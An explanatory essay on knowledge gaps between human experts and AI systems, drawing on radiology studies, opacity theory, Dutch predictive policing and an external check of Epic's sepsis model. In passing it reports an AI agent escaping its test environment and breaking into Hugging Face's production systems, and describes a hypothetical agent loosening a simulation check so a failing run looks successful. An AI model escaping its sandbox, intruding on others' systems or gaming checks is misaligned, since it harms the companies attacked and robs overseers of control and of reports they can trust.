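# Knowledge asymmetry between human experts and AI systems in hybrid teams, and the ethical concerns it creates

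## What does it mean for one member of a human-AI team to know more than the other?

A hybrid team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to the same decision or piece of work. Knowledge asymmetry exists when one member knows or can work out something relevant that another member does not know and cannot work out. A typical case is a doctor who reads a scan with the help of software, and much of the evidence about experts comes from medicine. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) also lists customer service, law, finance and industry as fields where AI supports human decisions.

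Knowledge asymmetry is the reason to form a human-AI team, since two members who always reached the same answer would gain nothing by consulting each other. It also creates ethical problems, because the person who signs a decision may be relying on something she cannot check, and nobody may be able to fully explain the decision to the people it affects.

Saying that software "knows" something is shorthand for saying that its output contains information about the case that a person lacks. The word implies nothing about understanding or awareness.

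### Who has the last word

Some researchers define a human-AI team more strictly. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a definition that requires shared intents, shared awareness of the situation and trust, but object that it gives no usable way to tell an AI teammate from a tool. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, require shared goals and members who adjust their actions to one another. These stricter conditions matter little for questions about knowledge. A program that prints a probability beside an X-ray shares no intentions with the radiologist, but it can still give her information she does not have.

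Who makes the final decision matters more than who knows more. In research, the AI usually advises and a person decides, so the person has to judge how much weight the advice deserves. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experimental studies and found that the AI advised others in 32 and managed others in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. Many of these experiments used games or simulations, so the counts reflect what researchers build more than what workplaces do.

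The roles can also be reversed, so that the AI decides and a person reviews. For example, software might mark scans as normal unless a radiologist overrules it. She then has to notice an error in the software's answer, even if it looks reasonable.

The members can also divide the work. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol recommend several ways to do this. Software can gather the clinical background before the radiologist reads the image, or draft the report afterward. A hospital can also sort cases by difficulty, leaving some entirely to the AI, some to the radiologist and some to both. Sorting requires someone to know in advance which member is better at which case, and if a case is sorted wrongly, the radiologist may never see a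 scan she should have read.

### A radiologist and a classifier

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied a team of this kind. They asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases from chest X-rays. The AI was a classifier, a program trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays to estimate the probability of each of several diseases from an image. Depending on the experimental condition, a radiologist received the image alone, the image with the classifier's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, the vital signs and the laboratory results. The classifier had no clinical histories, because privacy law and practical obstacles make them hard to collect for training.

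The study's model gives the idea of knowledge asymmetry a precise form. Let ω be the truth about a patient, with ω = 1 if the disease is present and ω = 0 if it is absent. The radiologist has a signal s_H, which is everything she draws on apart from the AI, and the classifier supplies a signal s_A. The classifier knows something the radiologist does not if its output should change her estimate even after she has used all her own evidence:

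P(ω = 1 | s_H, s_A) ≠ P(ω = 1 | s_H)

Swapping the two signals makes the same inequality describe information she has and the classifier lacks. Both inequalities can hold for the same patient. The model does not require the signals to be independent, and they rarely will be, since both members examine the same film.

Hemmer and colleagues trace such differences to two sources. Information asymmetry comes from having different inputs. The radiologist can talk to the patient and open the medical record, while the classifier has only the image. In a car, the AI may have information the human lacks, because a driving assistant may use laser sensor data that the driver never sees. Capability asymmetry comes from processing the same inputs differently or better. A trained model can detect very small variations in data, and a person can learn a task from a few examples and reason about causes.

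One way to separate a difference in information from a difference in skill is to give both team members the same inputs. If a radiologist and a classifier see only the same image, any remaining difference between them on that case lies in how they interpret it. The archive of past X-rays is harder to categorize. No radiologist has studied those 250,000 images, so they count as information, but they affect the new case only through the classifier's skill at reading pixels. The distinction is still useful because one team member can give the other a missing laboratory result but not the skill to read an image, so the two gaps need different remedies.

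In the experiment, the classifier's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but the clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they had useful information that the classifier lacked. "Accurate" here means close to the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The question of which member knows more therefore has no single answer, even for one scan.

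How AI ability compares with expert ability also depends on the year and the task. Agarwal and colleagues first issued their study in 2023 using a classifier from 2019, so the 78% is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. AI could already outperform experts on some narrow tasks before then. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but reports that demand for human radiologists still reached an all-time high. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the individual steps. The intrusion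 showed expert-level skill, though not necessarily expert judgement about whether to intrude. However, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems are vulnerable when cases differ from their training data, and that their confidence signals are hard to interpret across tasks. Rajpurkar told RSNA in July 2025 that general medical AI able to cover a senior resident's range of tasks was "not there yet", but that may no longer be true.

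### Not knowing what the other member knows

Unequal knowledge would be fairly easy to manage if each member knew what the other did and didn't know. Psychologists call this understanding of "who knows what" transactive memory. Chen and colleagues explain that developers in a software team specialise in different components, and the team works well when everyone knows whom to ask about each one. Even human groups often fail at this, because they tend to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one member knows.

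The problem is worse with an AI system. Users often misunderstand what the system can do, and Chen and colleagues note that they may take fluent wording or a confidence score as proof that its output is correct. The system may also lack information about what the user knows. The classifier in the X-ray experiment had no representation of the patient's history or of the possibility that the radiologist knew it.

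A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the classifier puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%, the blood test shows a normal white cell count, and, among patients with similar images, a normal count is three times as common without pneumonia as with it. If the classifier used only the image, the radiologist should lower the odds from 70:30 to 70:90, a probability of about 44%. If the classifier also used the blood count, she should keep the figure at 70%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so she needs to know whether the classifier used the blood count to choose the right figure.

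### From used cars to algorithms

The study of unequal knowledge draws heavily on economics. In 1970 George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a bad one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000, and half the cars are lemons. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, the average of the two values, so an owner who values her good car at $8,000 keeps it. As good cars leave the market, buyers lower their offers further, until mostly lemons remain.

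*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies this problem to AI products. Participants could make predictions themselves or delegate them to a system chosen from a pool of ten, some of which were lemons. When they had no information about quality, they delegated too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the lemons. Even when they saw both measures, participants delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The study simulated a consumer market, whereas a radiologist usually works with whatever system her hospital has bought. Still, it suggests that people can know how good a system is and not rely on it sensibly.

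Economists found a similar structure wherever one party, the principal, delegates to another, the agent. The agent may know facts that the principal does not (hidden knowledge) or act in ways the principal cannot observe (hidden action). Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and withdraw its authority. If the agent is vastly more capable, the relation may invert, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understands it. Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligence, not an X-ray classifier, but the point about monitoring applies to any system whose work the user cannot judge.

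The economic account only partly fits a hybrid team. Akerlof's seller gains by keeping quiet about a faulty gearbox, but a classifier has no such motive. Its users lack information because of how it was built, or because nobody asked for it. The company that sells the system does have a motive, since, as Erlei and colleagues note, providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. A hospital can therefore face both a seller that withholds information and a system that is opaque, meaning that users cannot find out why it produced an output. A contract that makes the seller disclose what it knows may do nothing about the opacity.

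*Knowledge Asymmetry* (Arab and Dominguez-Péry, 2022), a paper for a workshop held before that year's International Conference on Information Systems, brought the idea into research on hybrid teams. Arab and Dominguez-Péry asked how knowledge asymmetry is characterised in human-AI collaboration when it raises ethical concerns. Drawing on earlier work on knowledge asymmetry and knowledge transfer, they proposed four scenarios based on real cases and linked ethical concerns to each. In the subtitle, they ask whether people are "destined to become the ignorant lords of algorithms", which presumably means people who keep formal authority over systems but know too little to use it well. This shifts the question from prices and contracts to what a person in charge owes to others when she cannot fully judge the work done under her authority.

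### Why a classifier differs from a specialist colleague

Professionals already rely on people who know more than they do. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist cannot reproduce the cardiologist's judgement, and few people think this is unethical. If the classifier were just another specialist, there would be little new to explain.

But the two doctors share years of training, so the family doctor can follow the cardiologist's reasons and has some idea of where cardiologists tend to go wrong. She has much less to help her judge a classifier. Hemmer and colleagues describe AI models as encoding relationships found in training data, whereas people reason with beliefs about the physical and social world, and the two typically make different kinds of error. Her own experience of what makes a case hard may therefore be a poor guide to which cases the system is likely to get wrong.

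She can also call the cardiologist and ask. An image classifier like the one in the X-ray experiment gives only a number. A language model can answer follow-up questions, but Lou and colleagues warn that such systems can be overly accommodating and so create false confidence. If a language model changes its answer under questioning, it may only be reflecting how the user phrased the question, whereas a colleague's change of mind usually tells the questioner something about the case.

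Human experts and AI systems also differ in the sanctions they face. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats accountability as a way to manage information asymmetry, because those an agent answers to cannot see everything it does and need some means of calling it to account. The cardiologist can lose her licence, and she knows this before she acts. DeBardeleben gives the example of a scientist who could loosen a check in a failing computer simulation to make the run look successful, but who knows that the shortcut might later harm her career or standing. An AI agent with the same task could make the same change. Engineers could afterwards retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it would have no career or standing at stake when it acted.

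DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that nobody punishes an autopilot either, and that society holds manufacturers and operators responsible instead. He answers that liability affects the system only through the choices of the organisation around it, so it comes after the harm unless it leads to controls beforehand. He also admits that the pressure on human professionals is often weak and not always fair. His argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how much the fear of sanctions improves decisions. But the contrast between humans and AI systems holds even if that effect is small. When a radiologist and a classifier reach a wrong diagnosis together, only the radiologist can be sanctioned, even when the classifier had the better evidence.

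## Where do the gaps in knowledge come from?

The radiologists in the X-ray experiment could read clinical histories that the classifier never received. Missing inputs are the simplest of five causes of knowledge asymmetry. The other four are that people and models process the same inputs differently, experts never write down some of what they know, systems are opaque, and developers know things about their products that users never hear. A hospital that wants to close a gap has to know its cause, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

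### Facts the model never receives

In machine learning, an "unobservable" is a feature that influences an outcome but is unavailable to the model. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an outcome Y from features X, and other features Z also affect Y. The model can estimate only P(Y | X), while a person who sees some of Z can in principle get closer to P(Y | X, Z).

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hotline for reports of child abuse. A model scores each call using administrative records about the child and the family, but only the call screener hears what the caller says. Earlier field research found that screeners used such information to catch some cases they would have missed by following the model's score. In interviews, however, screeners were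 unsure which information the model had, the same difficulty the radiologist faced with the blood count.

Some unobservables would be easy to give the model. For example, a model may predict whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest from the brain's electrical activity alone, even though the hospital also has test results on file. Other facts, such as a patient's emotional state or a pupil's body language, are harder to turn into data. Holstein and colleagues note that recording them in a structured form often loses the context that makes them useful, which is one reason models lack them.

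Missing facts can also distort what a model learns. A child welfare agency records the outcome of a call only if a screener orders an investigation, so the training data contain no outcomes for the other calls. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 calls concern families with almost no official record. In 20 of them, the caller describes something alarming, the screener orders an investigation, and 10 children turn out to need protection. In the other 80, which are not investigated, 4 children need protection. The true rate is 14%, but the model learns a rate of 50% because it has outcomes only for the 20 investigated families. The usual statistical corrections assume that the screener has no relevant information that the model lacks, but here she heard the caller's description and the model has no record of it.

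Telling people what a model lacks may not be enough to improve their predictions. Holstein and colleagues asked 664 adults in the United States to predict house prices with the help of a model that could not use some of the features they saw. Participants who were reminded of this while they worked were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but their predictions were no more accurate. Those with little experience of browsing homes did worse if they heard about the missing features only during training, although reminders naming the specific features reduced the harm. Few participants were professionals, so the result may not apply to radiologists. But one plausible explanation applies to anyone, which is that a person who learns that a fact is missing from the model still has to work out how much that fact should change the estimate.

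### The same facts, processed differently

The second cause is what Hemmer and colleagues call capability asymmetry. They regard both it and information asymmetry as sources of complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone.

They also distinguish two ways a team can gain. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, an estate agent values it at $280,000 and a model estimates $330,000. The team can gain by using whichever estimate is closer for each house, which here is the agent's. It can also gain by averaging the two, which gives $305,000, closer than either estimate. But differences between members can also hinder a team. In human teams, people from different disciplines may be more creative but find it so hard to communicate that the benefit disappears.

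*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences more finely, into task definition, input, internal processing and output. Differences in task definition are easy to overlook. The paper cites a tool that hospitals used to predict patients' need for care. Its developers had used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for need, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. A doctor may disagree with such a tool even if she has no more information about the patient's costs, because she is judging need and the tool is estimating cost.

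The taxonomy counts past experience as input, along with present facts. A model may learn from limited data on many people's decisions, while a person learns mostly from her own cases but brings a lifetime of other experience to them. In processing, people's beliefs about causes help when a case is unlike any earlier one, but can also lead them to mistake coincidence for cause. A model may then draw a more reliable inference from a large dataset. In output, people often give different answers to the same case on different days, while standard models do not. People can also seek more information. A call screener can phone someone else who knows about the case, whereas the model can only recommend whether to investigate. This limit applies to prediction models but not to AI agents, which can gather information too.

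Rastogi and colleagues then used a simulation to ask how a team should combine its judgements as its members come to share more information. The quantity to predict is the sum of ten independent features plus random noise. Two simulated members, one standing for the human and one for the model, share some of the features and divide the rest equally. Each member learns a prediction rule from 8,000 examples. The team's prediction is a weighted average:

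team prediction = w × human prediction + (1 − w) × model prediction

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers computed the best value for each of 2,000 test cases.

When the human and the AI shared no features, the best weights more often combined both predictions in the same case. As they shared more, the best weights moved towards 0 or 1, so it became better to assign each case to one of them. When they shared all ten features, they made the same predictions and neither could improve on the other. These results depend on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. If they share eight features, each sees nine, and the human already has eight of the AI's nine.

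The set-up also shows how much a member could gain from better information. Each feature has a variance of 1, as does the noise, so a member's expected squared error is 1 plus the number of features it cannot see. That error is 6 when the members have no features in common, 2 when they have eight in common and 1 when they have all ten. Nobody can predict the noise, so the error that better information could remove is 5, 1 and 0 in these three cases. In a second simulation, the human had nine features and the model had only the tenth. The more informative that feature was, the more the model contributed to each decision, so the value of private information depends on how informative it is as well as how much of it there is.

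These results assume that the team knows the best weight for each case. Real teams do not, and Rastogi and colleagues accept that such teams may do worse. The simulation is too pessimistic in another respect, because a weighted average must lie between the two predictions. Suppose the members share no features, the human's features add up to 3 and the model's add up to 2. The best estimate is 5, but a weighted average of 3 and 2 cannot exceed 3. A team could therefore do better if its members shared the facts behind their predictions instead of only the predictions.

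### What experts never write down

Knowledge can be missing from the training data because nobody thought to record it, or because experts could not put it into words. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, distinguish "know-what", the conclusions experts can state, from "know-how", the practical skill they use to reach them. They spent eleven months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital, where 23 managers, most of them also practising radiologists, were deciding which AI tools to adopt.

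The managers fully evaluated five tools. One outlined brain tumours, one estimated the age of children's bones, two looked for breast cancer (in mammograms and in ultrasound images), and one picked out urgent chest X-rays. All five had impressive published results. The bone-age tool, for example, scored 0.989 on a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But all five disappointed the managers when the department tried them on its own cases. One manager complained that the tumour tool had included half the scalp in its outline.

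The managers looked for an explanation and came to question the labels. Developers train these tools on images with labels such as "malignant" or "benign", which they treat as the correct answers, or "ground truth". The best labels come from biopsies or from following patients for years, but these are expensive, so developers often use an expert's opinion. The label then contains the expert's conclusion but not how she reached it. The experts who labelled cases for the mammogram tool had looked only at the current image, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. In ordinary practice, a radiologist compares a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. Because the experts had not made this comparison, the tool could not learn it from their labels.

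A published score will not reveal this kind of gap if developers test the tool against the same kind of labels it learned from. The score measures agreement with the labels, which may be uncertain. Radiologists who estimate bone age use different reference atlases and disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that explanation methods would not solve the problem either. These methods might show how a tool reached its answer, but not whether the label was right.

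A machine learning model can learn some know-how that experts have never written down. A radiologist who cannot say how she recognises a tumour can still label it correctly, and a model can learn the pattern from her labels. This explains how a model could learn the skills she applies to the image itself, but not how it could learn what she does beyond the image, such as checking an old scan or discussing a puzzling case with a colleague until they agree.

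Despite the missing know-how, the managers went ahead with three of the five tools, for tumours, bone age and urgent X-rays. The existing methods for tumours and bone age were poor enough that an imperfect tool might be an improvement, and a radiologist would still read every urgent X-ray. The study covers one department and tools from 2019, so it cannot show how common the problem is now. But any model that learns from expert opinions, old or new, can lack the knowledge those opinions leave out.

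### Three kinds of opacity

Even a system with all the relevant facts may be opaque to its user. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons in *How the machine thinks*. A company or state may keep the system secret, the user may lack the technical training to understand it, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which useful models operate.

A credit score can involve all three. The bank does not show the applicant how it calculated the score. Even if it published the code, most applicants could not read it. If an applicant hired an engineer, the engineer might find that the model has millions of numerical settings and be unable to follow their combined effect on one application.

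In that last case, Rastogi and colleagues observe, one can always trace the exact computation behind a model's prediction, whereas people's explanations of their own decisions may not match how they made them. By that standard the model is more transparent than the radiologist. But a list of several million multiplications does not give her a reason she can weigh against a blood test, while a colleague's explanation, even an imperfect one, often does.

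Philosophers of science had already described a similar limit in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether she should believe the result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. A course might remove the opacity for someone who has never learned to program, but a calculation that would take her a thousand lifetimes to check by hand is essentially opaque.

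Two of Burrell's three kinds of opacity could disappear in principle. The owner of a secret system can disclose how it works, and a user who lacks training can acquire it or consult someone who has it. The third kind comes from the scale and form of a model. For a large neural network it is probably essential in Humphreys's sense, at least for a person working unaided, and using a simpler model may be the only way to avoid it entirely. Burrell recommended a mixture of regulation or audits, more transparent alternatives and education, depending on the application, and did not expect any single measure to be enough.

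Essential opacity means only that a person cannot know *every* relevant element. A radiologist who cannot follow a classifier's calculations may still learn that it often misses small fractures. Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow because opacity involves more than having too many calculations to check. Beisbart proposes defining opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. On this view opacity can come in degrees, so an explanation method might reduce it without removing it.

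### What developers know and users do not

Developers often know who labelled a model's data, which patients the data came from, where the model failed in testing and what has changed since the last version. This information could help users judge the model even if they cannot see inside it. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, managers were frustrated that they could not see who had labelled the data for the bone-age tool. One manager would have trusted the tool more if she had known that the labels came from specialists who had read thousands of such images, rather than from newly trained college students.

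Updates can create a similar gap. At the time of the study, American rules required developers to submit a fixed version of a diagnostic tool for approval and to seek approval again for any change, so a hospital could at least assume it was still using the version it had tested. Where no such rule applies, a developer could change a system without its users noticing, and their experience of its earlier mistakes might then mislead them.

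Organisations that keep an algorithm secret usually argue that disclosure would give away trade secrets or help people to game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that these concerns can also hide self-serving behaviour. They accept some secrecy, but think that far less of it is justified when disclosure can be partial, staged or limited to selected audiences. For example, an auditor might see training data that a competitor could not. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise managers buying these tools to question vendors about their labels and to treat reluctance to answer as a serious warning sign.

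Developers do not always have the missing information. Nobody had tried the bone-age tool outside the hospital that developed it, so its makers could not have known how well it would work elsewhere. In other cases, the user's own organisation has the information. When the managers tested the chest X-ray tool, they relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed the number of scans it marked as urgent. A radiologist who had not heard about that decision could easily misunderstand a "normal" result from the tool.

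### Which gaps close as models improve

Better models reduce capability asymmetry only where people are ahead. If radiologists still handle unusual cases better than a classifier does, improving the classifier will narrow the gap. Where the classifier is ahead, improving it widens the gap, and radiologists become less able to check its answers by reading the images themselves.

Information asymmetry depends more on access than on skill. A model that can read both text and images could use the clinical histories that the classifier in the X-ray experiment lacked, if the hospital can lawfully supply them. But if an X-ray contains no trace of the patient's white cell count, no model can recover the count from it. A model also can't use what a doctor notices while talking to a patient unless someone finds a way to record it.

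A stronger model trained on the same labels will not supply the know-how missing from them. It may just reproduce the labels, including their omissions, more faithfully. Labels based on biopsies or long-term outcomes would help because they do not depend on one expert's reading of an image, but they cost money and take time to collect.

Making a system more accurate does not reduce secrecy or users' lack of training, and it may make the system more opaque if the improvement comes from a larger model. Users of even a very accurate system will learn what the developer knows about its data, limits and updates only if the developer discloses it or someone else investigates.

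## What forms does the asymmetry take in real workplaces?

The causes of knowledge asymmetry usually occur together. A single hospital may have missing records, opaque software and a secretive vendor, so it also helps to look at the effects on the team, including who knows what, who can check it and what goes wrong. These effects can be grouped into four situations: a system may hold more knowledge than its users but be unable to explain its outputs; experts may know something important that the system lacks; a go-between may hold the knowledge that connects the system to its users; or nobody who uses the system may know how well it works. This grouping does not come from the research literature, and it is separate from the four scenarios that Arab and Dominguez-Péry proposed. One documented case of each situation shows how it can arise, but not how often it does.

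### A system that may know more but cannot show why

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on radiologists at a large American teaching hospital that had already adopted AI tools. The researchers observed three departments for more than 500 hours over ten months, following 40 radiologists and taking notes on over 1,000 diagnoses.

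The chest department used a tool that circled possible lung nodules (small spots that may be cancerous) on CT scans. The breast department's tool marked areas of a mammogram that it classified as malignant. The children's department used a tool that estimated bone maturity from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks, had strong published results, and gave no reasons for their results on individual scans. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output.

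In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. These disagreements made the radiologists less certain, because they could not tell what the tool had responded to. One breast radiologist saw that the tool had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical to her.

Only the chest radiologists regularly took their tool's results into account. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in on it, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks did not show the radiologist why the tool had circled a spot, but they let him judge the spot for himself.

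The breast radiologists also had marks to follow up, but they usually dismissed them after a brief look. Each of them typically evaluated over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each case. The tool also did little to help with their hardest problem, which was judging whether an abnormality they had already found was malignant. A mark without reasons could not settle that question, and they would not cancel a biopsy because the tool had left a worrying area unmarked. The marks were more help to chest radiologists, whose main worry was overlooking a nodule.

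In the children's department, the radiologists had little to check the tool against. They estimated bone age by comparing one X-ray with a textbook that shows a standard image for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. When it disagreed with them, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. There was a method for highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced this algorithm's estimate, but the hospital's version did not include it.

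Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three factors may affect whether doctors investigate an AI result: whether it can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence they can consult. The study cannot show which matters most, because it covered only three departments and the chest radiologists had the advantage on more than one factor.

The study does not establish that the chest department used its tool better than the other two departments used theirs, because the researchers did not have full information about what later happened to the patients. In one case, a radiologist was worried about an area of breast tissue that the tool had not marked. The patient came back for more images, and a second radiologist judged the area benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a visit, but without long-term follow-up nobody could be sure that the tool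 was right. Ignoring a tool may be sensible if it is often wrong, but the breast and children's radiologists had no quick way to tell which disagreements deserved attention.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when doctors open an AI result without relating it to their own reasoning, the arrangement is close to automation. This fits doctors who accept every result, but those who ignore every result are in effect working alone. Rajpurkar described both risks in the 2025 RSNA release when he said "we're stuck between distrust and dependence".

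### Experts who know what the system lacks

When an AI tool circles part of a scan without explanation, a radiologist may not know whether she or the tool has missed something. In other cases, an expert can be quite confident that the system is wrong.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted separately by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments,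 and web access. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

This was an evaluation rather than ordinary work, but it resembles an arrangement that many forecasts of AI progress assume, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and judge the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The organisers stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas resembled those the original authors had started with, but those authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on tables of data 1 out of 6.

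The agents lacked judgement about evidence. In the personality project, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, one of the original authors, pointed out that this may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper has changed.

In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model that might reveal falling accuracy. None worked well, and the agent concluded that no signal of this kind would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that these signals fail, so he accepted that result. But he objected to the conclusion, because a few failures don't show that every other signal would fail too.

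The agents could get criticism without human help. A reviewing program that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and found many of the faults the authors later found. But it listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. A manager who relied on that tool would have had a complete paper, working code and a favourable review, and might not have realised how weak the research was.

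People's knowledge of the agents was also imperfect. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nearly all who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents in fact overcame every obstacle except the one software bug.

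Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the results depended on one model, they repeated the project on tables of data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset to use but made many of the same mistakes. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

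The original researchers were unusually well placed to check the work because they had spent months on the same questions. Few organisations have a reviewer like that for every task they might delegate to an agent. If people stopped doing this kind of research themselves, there might eventually be nobody with the experience to reject a bad result.

### A go-between who holds the knowledge

Some organisations try to reduce the knowledge asymmetry by assigning someone to explain the system to its users. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied such an arrangement in the Dutch police over 31 months.

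The police had built a program called the Crime Anticipation System to predict where and when crimes such as burglary, car theft and robbery were most likely. It divided the country into small squares and learned from three years of records for each square. Its 47 variables included the time since the last burglary, the average house price and the average age of the inhabitants. Every week it produced new maps, with darker squares showing higher predicted risk. The police wanted to use these predictions to decide where to send patrols and other resources.

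The knowledge needed to use the maps was spread across three groups. The data scientists knew how they had built the model, but they worked in a different building and rarely spoke with the police managers who were its intended users. The managers knew police work but found the system so foreign that they left it to others. One of them told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The intelligence officers worked between the two groups and passed the predictions to the managers, although at first they knew little about machine learning or what the police needed.

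Waardenburg and colleagues found that the intelligence officers began as messengers, who listed the predictions and passed them on. When this did not work, they became interpreters, who tried to understand the predictions and explain them in terms that suited police work. They learned a good deal about policing but never worked out how the model reached its results. Finally, they became curators, who replaced the model's predictions with their own judgements. Their advice increasingly met the managers' needs, and their influence grew.

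Suppose, for example, that the map gives one neighbourhood a high risk of burglary. An intelligence officer cannot find a reason for it and looks through recent cases. He decides that another neighbourhood is more worrying and recommends sending patrols there. The manager receives a single recommendation and may not know whether it came from the model, the officer or both. If burglaries then rise in the neighbourhood on the map, she may blame the model for the officer's decision. The data scientists are unlikely to correct her, since they met the intelligence officers only about twice a year.

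The officers' judgement may have been better than the model's, since they could look into cases and talk to colleagues. An ethnography can show how the advice changed, but not whether it became more accurate. The ethical problem exists either way, because people cannot properly question a decision without knowing who made it.

The model used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that gives each variable a weight. Someone with access to the weights can calculate how much each variable contributed to a prediction. The researchers report that the system was still opaque in practice, even to the data scientists, because of the amount of data and the number of predictions. The distance between the data scientists and the intelligence officers probably made this worse, and more contact might have answered some of the officers' questions.

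### Users who do not know how well the system works

The Dutch intelligence officers at least knew they were replacing the model's predictions, but with a poor warning system, it is possible that nobody in the building knows anything is wrong.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, although little independent evidence of its accuracy was public. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

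Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so 88% were false alarms. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or two-thirds of them. In most of the cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who did not, a rough indication of how often its alerts could have given doctors information they had not already acted on.

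The researchers also rated the model's overall accuracy on the usual scale, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.63, but Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

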